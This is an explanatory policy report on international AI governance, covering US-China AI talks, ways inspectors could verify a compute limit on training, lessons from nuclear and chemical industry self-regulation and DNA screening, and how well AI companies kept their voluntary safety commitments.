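Chinese and American officials held a dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks in September 2026, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. It was the first held as part of trade talks, though the two governments had met about AI in Geneva in 2024. At their Washington summit a few days later, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

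The two governments' accounts of their September agreement largely match. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both describe the dialogue and the channel. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua still called it AI. More importantly, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents the channel is for or what each side would have to tell the other. A channel also helps only if both sides use it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

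Accounts of the November summit in Shenzhen differ more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump* (2026) reports a proposal by Xi, not an agreement, that the two countries coordinate more closely on AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader understanding but doesn't list the guardrails. Neither side has explained how the military agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

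Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, first as covering "any military decisions" and later as covering the launch of a "major military operation". Under the second, narrower description, a general could order an attack and leave each drone to pick its own targets. Both armed forces could probably comply without changing anything, much as the whaling nations complied with their quotas. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower but clearer statement that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

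None of these understandings is a treaty, and nobody has shown that they have changed what either country does. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* thought the new working groups could still help stop disputes from escalating.

### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Governments could agree to ban the use of more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a limit on compute to one on a model's abilities. Officials can measure compute before the model exists, while tests of a finished model may miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. To check compliance, inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they have been used for.

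In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms that could help govern chips, from tools already in use to ideas that exist only on paper. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so secret projects at chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further along than the ratings suggest.

Each country would begin by declaring its large data centres and the AI chips in them. Inspectors could compare the declarations with customs data and chipmakers' sales records. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation, so inspectors would have few sets of records to check. A registry that tracks each chip from the factory to the scrapyard would take more engineering but no new science. The chips already sold are a bigger problem. If smugglers have brought around a million chips into China,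 sales records might show that the chips went missing in Southeast Asia, but not where they are now.

Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and count the chips, which they could do today. To find undeclared sites, they could look for heat in infrared images and for unusual electricity use. An H200 chip performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that in training. A run at the limit would therefore need:

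10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 29,000 chips for 100 days

29,000 × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 41 megawatts

A site of this size would use about as much power as more than 30,000 American homes, so it would be hard to hide. But electricity use alone isn't enough to tell AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often monitoring electricity use would raise false alarms.

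A chip can also help to prove where it is, as the proposed Chip Security Act would require. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away:

300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600

A delayed reply can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but the chip can't seem closer unless someone extracts its secret key and answers from another machine. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

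Finding out what the chips did is much harder. Cloud companies already record their customers' chip use for billing, and software has recognised AI training from such data with 95% accuracy. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 large jobs are secret training runs, and that the software misclassifies 5% of the secret runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would flag 95 secret runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested the software against developers who disguise their training as something else.

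Another proposal, from the researcher Yonadav Shavit, relies on sampling. During training, chips would regularly save the model's weights and record a digital fingerprint of them. Inspectors would later pick chips at random and rerun short stretches of the training, on computers that both sides trust, to see whether the fingerprints match. If a banned run used 1% of a country's declared chips, a random sample of 300 would very probably include at least one of them:

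1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Inspectors could therefore cover a very large number of chips with few checks, as long as the records are accurate and the country has declared all its chips. But nobody has yet developed a version that is secure and efficient enough for frontier training.

Chips could also meter their own use. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and an owner might tamper with them. One design that is harder to tamper with would scatter 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip, taking up less than 1% of it. Another would put a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip and erase its keys if someone breaks in. Neither design has a working prototype. A government could probably still defeat such protections on a few chips in a laboratory, but doing so on thousands would be slow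 and likely to leave traces.

| Step | Ready today | Prototype or near-term | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and sites | Customs data, cloud billing records | Chip registry, identity checks on cloud customers | Chip fingerprints that nobody can forge |
| Confirm the declarations | Site visits, rough power readings | Location checks by signal delay | Location hardware that resists tampering |
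| Check what ran | Classifying jobs at cooperative companies | Classifying jobs that developers have disguised | Tamper-resistant meters, training records for sampling |

Some designs would let a regulator switch a chip off by refusing to renew its licence, but few governments would want chips that a foreign power could disable. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking. Nvidia denied the chip had any. Several governments could share control of the switch, but Ansari considers that speculative. A meter in Nvidia's chips would also achieve little unless Huawei put one in its own.

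### An AI counterpart of the IAEA

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor whether members' own regulators apply them, and share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does with peaceful nuclear technology. The agency could grow out of the existing network of government testing institutes, which would begin by testing frontier models and only later try out audits and inspections of data centres. Under a companion Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that met the standards could import advanced chips.

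The import rule resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, which gave hesitant countries a reason to join. It would work best on countries that buy all their chips abroad. It would have less force against China and the United States, the two countries whose participation matters most. China increasingly makes its own chips, and American companies design most of the world's chips, though they depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines.

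Many of the scholars Hatz reviewed doubt that a copy of the IAEA would suit AI, and some expect several overlapping bodies instead. Hatz also reports a political lesson from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. China could object, as the Soviet Union did, to any limit that froze each country's stock of chips, since the United States has perhaps nine times as much AI compute.

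### How far nuclear inspections are a guide

Nuclear inspectors do best when they count physical objects from a few suppliers, and AI chips fit that description. Belfield thinks governments would need to watch only 5 to 10 companies. If training runs keep growing, the largest in 2030 could need five gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people. Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification concludes that checking an AI treaty could become no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already managed, if governments prepare and focus on hardware.

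The comparison with uranium fails for finished models. Diverting uranium leaves less than the records show, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and counting chips doesn't detect the copy.

The quantity that inspectors must look for also keeps shrinking. The IAEA's 25-kilogram threshold for uranium has stayed the same for decades. By the Epoch researchers' estimate, the compute needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. Over five years, that reduces it by a factor of:

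2^(60 ÷ 8) ≈ 181

If the trend continued, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 160 in 2031. Those chips would fit in 20 servers and use roughly as much power as a supermarket, so inspectors would be very unlikely to find them. Governments could lower the limit every year, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly, but a lower limit would soon cover universities and ordinary businesses. A compute limit could delay the spread of a dangerous ability by several years, but not prevent it permanently.

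Developers could also evade the limit more directly by splitting a training run among several sites. Start-ups have already done this over ordinary internet connections for models of up to 10 billion parameters, which are small by frontier standards. Alternatively, developers could secretly train a large model and use its answers to train a smaller, legal one.

Inspections can expose secrets in both nuclear arms control and AI. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted warheads that were covered to hide their design. An inspector in a data centre might see a company's code or a military project. A trusted execution environment, which is a protected area inside a chip, could in principle let inspectors verify one fact about a computation without seeing the rest. Nvidia's H100 chip has one, but it is better suited to tasks on a single chip than to a training run on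 thousands.

AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. The IAEA opened in 1957, and its inspectors did not get the Additional Protocol until 1997. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms such as meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips with them would take another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and 2035. Governments can require such features only while a few companies make all the advanced chips, and Ansari expects that leverage to fade between about 2032 and 2036.

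### Should agreement wait for verification?

Supporters of an early agreement argue that inspectors don't have to catch every violation. In the 1980s the American negotiator Paul Nitze defined effective verification as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A small secret training run would usually give a country little advantage, so missing it might not matter. By this standard, governments could probably already verify compliance with a limit on very large data centres, using site visits, satellites and electricity records.

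Nuclear history gives some support for building up AI agreements in stages. The first Soviet-American limits on missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites and similar means, and the two countries accepted on-site inspections of missiles only in 1987. Ansari recommends a similar progression for AI, from national rules to agreements between two countries and then a full treaty. But the 1972 agreement also shows the danger of limiting only what is easy to see. It froze the number of missile launchers, and both sides then put more warheads on each missile. A limit on data centres could likewise lead developers to work harder on efficient training methods.

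Opponents reply that an agreement nobody can verify would restrain only the countries that choose to obey it. Their best evidence is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew under a treaty without inspections. None of the programme's tens of thousands of workers revealed its scale until 1989, which weakens the case for relying on whistleblowers, as supporters sometimes do. Chip smuggling is a more recent warning, because nobody has a reliable count of the chips that reached China illegally. An unverified limit might also restrain American companies more than Chinese ones, since a free press and independent courts make secrets harder to keep in the United States. A government that expected the first superintelligent AI to bring lasting dominance might cheat whatever the penalty.

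The opponents' argument is strong against promises about how a country uses AI, because no inspector can tell from a missile's flight whether a person or a program chose the target. It is weaker against limits on large data centres, because a satellite can find a 41-megawatt building. Nobody can check the promise that Bessent described in November. The United States and China have not announced talks on commitments that they could check, such as limits on large data centres.

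## Industry self-regulation before AI

Companies can agree on safety rules without waiting for a treaty or a new law, and they usually know their technology better than officials do. But they also have reasons to be lenient with themselves. US nuclear operators and chemical makers began policing themselves after disasters, with very different results. Biologists began before any disaster, first with genetic engineering and later with orders for synthetic DNA.

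### Why companies police one another, and why they cheat

In a full system of self-regulation, members agree on a standard, inspect one another, and penalise those who fall short through embarrassment, higher costs or expulsion. They have most reason to do this when outsiders can't tell a careful company from a careless one, because one company's accident then hurts them all. Jennifer Nash, writing in a National Academies volume, found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes on members only in industries that the public and government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

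A shared reputation also creates a temptation. Suppose that 26 companies run reactors, and that a serious accident at any one of them would cost each company $1 billion in lost business. One company could spend $50 million on precautions that cut the chance of an accident at its own plant by one percentage point. The average saving would be:

0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million for that company

0.01 × 26 × $1 billion = $260 million for all 26

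To the industry as a whole, the precautions are worth five times their cost, but the company loses $40 million by taking them. It does better by free-riding on the reputation that others pay for. To deter it, the other companies need a penalty that outweighs the $40 million even after allowing for the chance that they never notice the free-riding. The same is true of a state tempted to break a treaty.

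*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) discusses two related problems. Under adverse selection, poor performers join a programme to hide behind its good reputation. Under moral hazard, members adopt the rules on paper but skip the expensive parts. Penalties are hard to arrange because competition law often limits how far rival companies may punish one another.

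A very large company may act even if others free-ride, because it bears so much of the damage to the industry's reputation. The threat of legislation can also make members comply, but a voluntary programme can remove that threat. American power companies that opposed regulation of toxic coal ash adopted a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash, according to the Oil Spill Commission's report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster.

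### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated called for strict government standards, but also told the industry to set and police its own. That December the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since.

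The Oil Spill Commission described how INPO's inspections worked around 2010, when 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. A team of about 20 visited each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two more on site, and watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO paid industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as the people they inspected.

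The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives privately and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1, and one former nuclear executive compared the recognition to winning an Academy Award. The chairman of American Electric Power told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was happening at his nuclear plant but knew less about two of his coal-fired units.

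Good grades also lower the premiums that companies pay a mutual insurer to cover on-site damage to their plants. (Liability to the public is separate.) A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its coverage.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, backs up this self-regulation. According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), part of which the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) wrote, if a company doesn't report a breach of federal rules, INPO makes sure the NRC learns of it. INPO can also bypass a company's chief executive and go to its board, and as a last resort suspend the company's membership.

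The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO needed the regulator. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including staff asleep on the job. For more than two years INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. The NRC shut the plant down in 1987. INPO's criticism carried great weight by then. When the company proposed a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

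### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 91% in 2010. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Both are measures of reliability, but they also provide some evidence about safety, since a plant that keeps breaking down relies on its safety systems more often.

The improvement had other causes besides INPO. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. From the late 1990s, many states deregulated electricity, and companies that specialised in running reactors bought plants. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% increase in operating efficiency. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) modelled INPO's effect and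 concluded that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit, though every American operator is a member, so there are no American non-members to compare them with.

The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it looks. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as:

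3 ÷ 4,500 = 1 in 1,500 reactor-years

At that rate, a fleet of about 95 reactors would have one meltdown every 16 years. There has also been at least one close call. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had taken years to form, and neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had caught it.

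The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticized both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for inspecting some plants too leniently. It has also asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Outsiders can't easily check, because INPO keeps its reports and grades secret. INPO argues that plant staff would not speak frankly otherwise. That is plausible, but the secrecy leaves the public relying on the NRC to notice if INPO becomes too lenient.

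The political scientist Joseph Rees gave the best-known explanation of INPO's success in *Hostages of Each Other*. His main argument was that, after Three Mile Island, each company understood that the worst operator could ruin them all. Rees also credited the small number of companies and the government regulation that limited competition between them, which let them share what they knew without helping a rival. He described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that INPO could turn to if a member ignored it.

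Some of these conditions are now weakening. Camacho found that of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, many of them start-ups, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Of the other eight, one hoped to join, three said they might, and four gave no answer. An adviser to one of the three said it was too early to commit fully. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended plans for fewer government inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture, which, if Rees is right, depends partly on those inspections.

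### Responsible Care

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% in 1980. Canadian companies started a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership a few years later.

The American programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering areas including pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. The codes specified what procedures companies should have but let them choose their own targets. A company required to keep reducing waste could comply by redesigning its production or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could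 expel members but had expelled none for failing to comply.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. The study used a federal database in which plants must report their toxic chemical releases, and covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate.

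When the programme began, members polluted more than comparable non-members, as one would expect if companies with something to hide were keen to join. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction without having done better than the industry as a whole.

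The evidence that Responsible Care made its members worse is less solid. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that looked at changes within each company over time. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not sped up its members' progress. The association replied that it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

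Economists later repeated the comparison with data up to 2001 and a better correction for which companies chose to join. They found that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% but reduced accidents, by about three a year per 100 plants under one method and by 0.7 under another. The size of the reduction in accidents is therefore uncertain, but it complicates the usual verdict that the program was only public relations.

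One likely reason for the split is that companies bear more of the harm from explosions than from routine emissions. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its workers and makes the news. Routine emissions mostly harm other people, few of whom know which company to blame. King and Lenox observed that the programme was meant to protect the industry's reputation, which a trade association can also do by influencing public opinion.

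### What outside certification changed

The association announced in 2002 that independent auditors would have to certify every member, which many critics had asked for. Certification began in 2005, and all members had to complete it by the end of 2007. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, in which King sums up what effective programmes share, mentions a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

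*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members' plants with others before and after third-party certification was introduced, using data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no significant effect on accidents. A companion study of 821 plants, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), found no discernible average effect on emissions. Certification may still have had some effect, but a large improvement should have been visible.

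An early draft of the emissions study, by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), helps to explain why. The auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals but did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company could pass with modest goals. Government rules also grew to cover more of the programme's original activities, from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, which left less for a voluntary programme to add.

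The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6% since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 plants undergo outside audits. Without figures for non-members, we can't tell how much of the decline is due to the program, which was also the problem with the industry's success in the 1990s.

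### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and his colleagues published an open letter in three leading journals calling for a halt to some recombinant DNA experiments. They worried that bacteria might pick up resistance to antibiotics, or genes that cause cancer. The biologists had no inspectors and no power to punish anyone, but as far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied until the Asilomar conference the following February.

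The pause had unusual advantages. It lasted about seven months, covered only certain experiments, and applied to a small field in which people knew one another's work. Scientists do experiments largely to publish them, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to reveal it to get credit. These advantages were absent in secret military research, and Soviet weapons scientists went on to engineer bacteria.

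At Asilomar the scientists agreed to match safeguards to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and the most dangerous experiments were still off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, turned these recommendations into rules for everyone who received its money.

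The NIH needed no new law to enforce its rules on recombinant DNA, because it already decided who received its grants and could take them away from scientists who broke the rules. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco who had used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH approved it destroyed the results and started again. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without his university's permission. He lost several federal grants and resigned as head of his department.

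The funding rules did not bind private companies. Congress considered bills to cover them but passed none, and most companies said they would follow the rules voluntarily. Some cities went further. Issues in Science and Technology describes how a citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, met twice a week through the autumn of 1976, under threat of a complete ban. The city's 1977 ordinance required a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, beyond what the NIH asked. Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the rules can't have been much of an obstacle.

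The pause and the rules did very well on three of the yardstick's four steps: adoption, compliance and behaviour. Their effect on harm was probably small, because the experiments turned out to be much less dangerous than Berg's group had feared. The NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. The pause still wasn't a mistake, because nobody knew in 1974 that the danger was so low, and it delayed research by only a few months.

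### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists now order much of their DNA from companies that build it to a customer's design. In principle, someone could order parts of a dangerous virus, so many of these companies screen their orders. They compare the requested sequence with those of listed pathogens and toxins, and if it matches one, they check who the customer is and why the customer wants it.

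In 2006 a Guardian journalist had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address. In 2009 a group of companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening procedure. The usual estimate, from the industry itself, is that members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026) found that adoption of such voluntary standards was uneven and that nobody enforced them. In 2024 MIT researchers showed that it was still easy to buy material that should have raised questions.

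Free-riding is a particular problem for DNA screening. Screening costs money and delays orders without benefiting honest customers, so a company that skips it can be cheaper and faster. The remaining 20% of capacity also matters more than it would for pollution, because an attacker needs only one careless seller, while cleaning up 80% of an industry's emissions removes most of the harm. Screening still stops people who don't know which seller to try, and it leaves a record for investigators. Benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make DNA itself, may bypass the sellers.

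Governments have begun to attach screening conditions to research funding, much as the NIH attached safety conditions to its grants in 1976. Under a 2024 American policy, federally funded scientists were to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders, starting in spring 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. His AI Action Plan in July again called for tying federal funds to screening.

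Rules based on funding don't cover private buyers, so legislators have also proposed general requirements. The European Commission included screening in its proposal for a Biotech Act in December 2025. In early 2026, US senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening. When Berman's article appeared that April, most countries still had no explicit requirement. Berman wants a binding international agreement, but thinks large economies could do much by denying market access to companies that don't screen.

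### What made the difference

| Programme | Who checks | Cost of falling short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Its own staff and engineers from other plants | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, NRC action | Much better plant performance, partly thanks to INPO |
| Responsible Care | Each company, then outside auditors from 2005 | Very little in practice | No gain on emissions, probably fewer accidents |
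| Recombinant DNA rules | Colleagues, then universities and the NIH | Lost standing, later lost grants | Nearly everyone complied |
| DNA order screening | Mostly the seller itself | Very little | Many large sellers screen, with gaps |

The clearest difference is that INPO and the NIH rules had someone outside the group who could penalize noncompliance. Inspection alone seems to do less. Responsible Care did not become noticeably more effective after it added independent auditors, and oversight without penalties likewise made no visible difference to how well treaties worked. What inspectors examine also matters. INPO's inspectors watch operators run a plant, while Responsible Care's auditors checked whether a company had a management system.

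Self-interest helped too. An emergency shutdown costs a nuclear operator roughly $10 million, according to an INPO executive, so much of INPO's advice pays for itself. Chemical companies had a similar reason to prevent explosions, but much less reason to cut emissions.

It is hard to say which of these conditions is essential, because INPO had nearly all of them at once. The Oil Spill Commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, but warned that oil companies were more varied than nuclear operators and had more secrets to protect from one another. It also insisted that the institute be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby, which had a record of opposing stricter safety rules. The industry nevertheless set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute in 2011.

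## What AI companies promised and what they did

AI companies made their first joint safety promises to a government in July 2023. They have since made more at an international summit in Seoul and in their own policies. As with the early Responsible Care codes, a company that broke these promises faced no set penalty. But the promises are published, so outsiders can compare them with what the companies did.

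### The White House and Seoul commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models by red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights against theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-made images and sound, and publish reports on their models' abilities and limits. The last two commitments, to research risks to society and to work on problems such as climate change and cancer, were vaguer.

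The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best model.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made a more demanding promise, and four more joined later. Each would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, setting the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explaining how it would keep its models below them. If it couldn't keep a model below the thresholds, it would not develop or release it. But each company chose its own thresholds, so it could keep the promise by choosing ones it never expected its models to reach. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025.

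### From threshold to safeguard

In a safety framework, a company names a dangerous ability, such as giving someone with basic scientific training serious help in making a biological weapon. The company decides in advance what protections a model with that ability would need, then tests each new model for the ability. If a model has it and the protections aren't ready, the company has to wait until they are.

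Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the policy grouped model abilities and the protections they required into "AI Safety Levels". Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before its models reached the next level.

The tests need a safety margin because a model can gain an ability between one test and the next. The 2023 policy called for new tests each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold, and for warning signs set to appear at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would gain the ability. A model that narrowly passed one round would be tested again at four times the compute, which is still within the sixfold margin.

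In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third safety level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. In one trial, people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using the model scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it added classifiers to block dangerous biology questions and tightened security around the weights. In this case the framework changed what the company did before release, and there is no such evidence for most voluntary promises.

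The same episode also shows how easily a company can change the rules it has to follow, even shortly before they apply. Eight days before the release, Anthropic revised the policy so that the third level's security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the weights. That may have been a sensible correction to a standard written before anyone knew what meeting it would take.

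OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has let the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### Scores for keeping promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of those commitments. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

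The average company met 53% of the items. OpenAI scored highest with 25 of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 got no points for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two of the three items, and the remaining two companies, Google and Amazon, evidently met one each:

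(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (16 × 3) = 8 ÷ 48 ≈ 17%

Companies scored highest on marking AI-made images and sound, with an average of 92%. But half of them made no such models and got the points automatically. The eight that made them averaged 84%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a clear arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

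These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company may protect its model weights well but have good reason not to explain how. The promises were also so vague that a point could be easy to earn. Meta got a point for "protecting children" because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes child abuse harder to detect.

Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69%, against 45% for the second. This is a better start than Responsible Care, which dirtier plants were more likely to join. The gap also suggests that many early signers promised things they already did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, since nobody can tell from the public record.

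Two later scorecards used stricter standards. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had six experts grade seven companies on 33 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for planning how to keep control of AI as capable as humans. Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored 52%.

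The three scorecards rank roughly the same companies highest, but their overall scores differ because they measure different things. A company can do most of what it loosely promised in 2023 and still fall far short of what a nuclear or aviation regulator would expect.

### Late and missing reports

Publishing a safety report is among the easiest promises to keep and to check, yet companies have failed to keep it. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, calling that version experimental, but published no safety report until 16 April, 22 days later. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no safety report at all, saying it was not a frontier model.

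xAI published a draft framework in time for the Paris summit and said it would finish it by 10 May 2025. It did so on 20 August. Its Grok 4 model had by then been on sale for six weeks without a safety report.

When a company published its report late, people outside the company couldn't tell for several weeks whether it had run the tests, even though millions of people were already using the model. Companies could excuse these delays because their promises depended on words like "frontier" and "release", which they interpreted themselves.

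Promises of resources are harder to check. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team doing this research, that the team never got close to that share. OpenAI had disbanded the team by then.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's framework, as PC Gamer quotes it, required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. That would be a much bigger sacrifice than compute or a few weeks' delay. Version 3.0 of the framework, published on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment.

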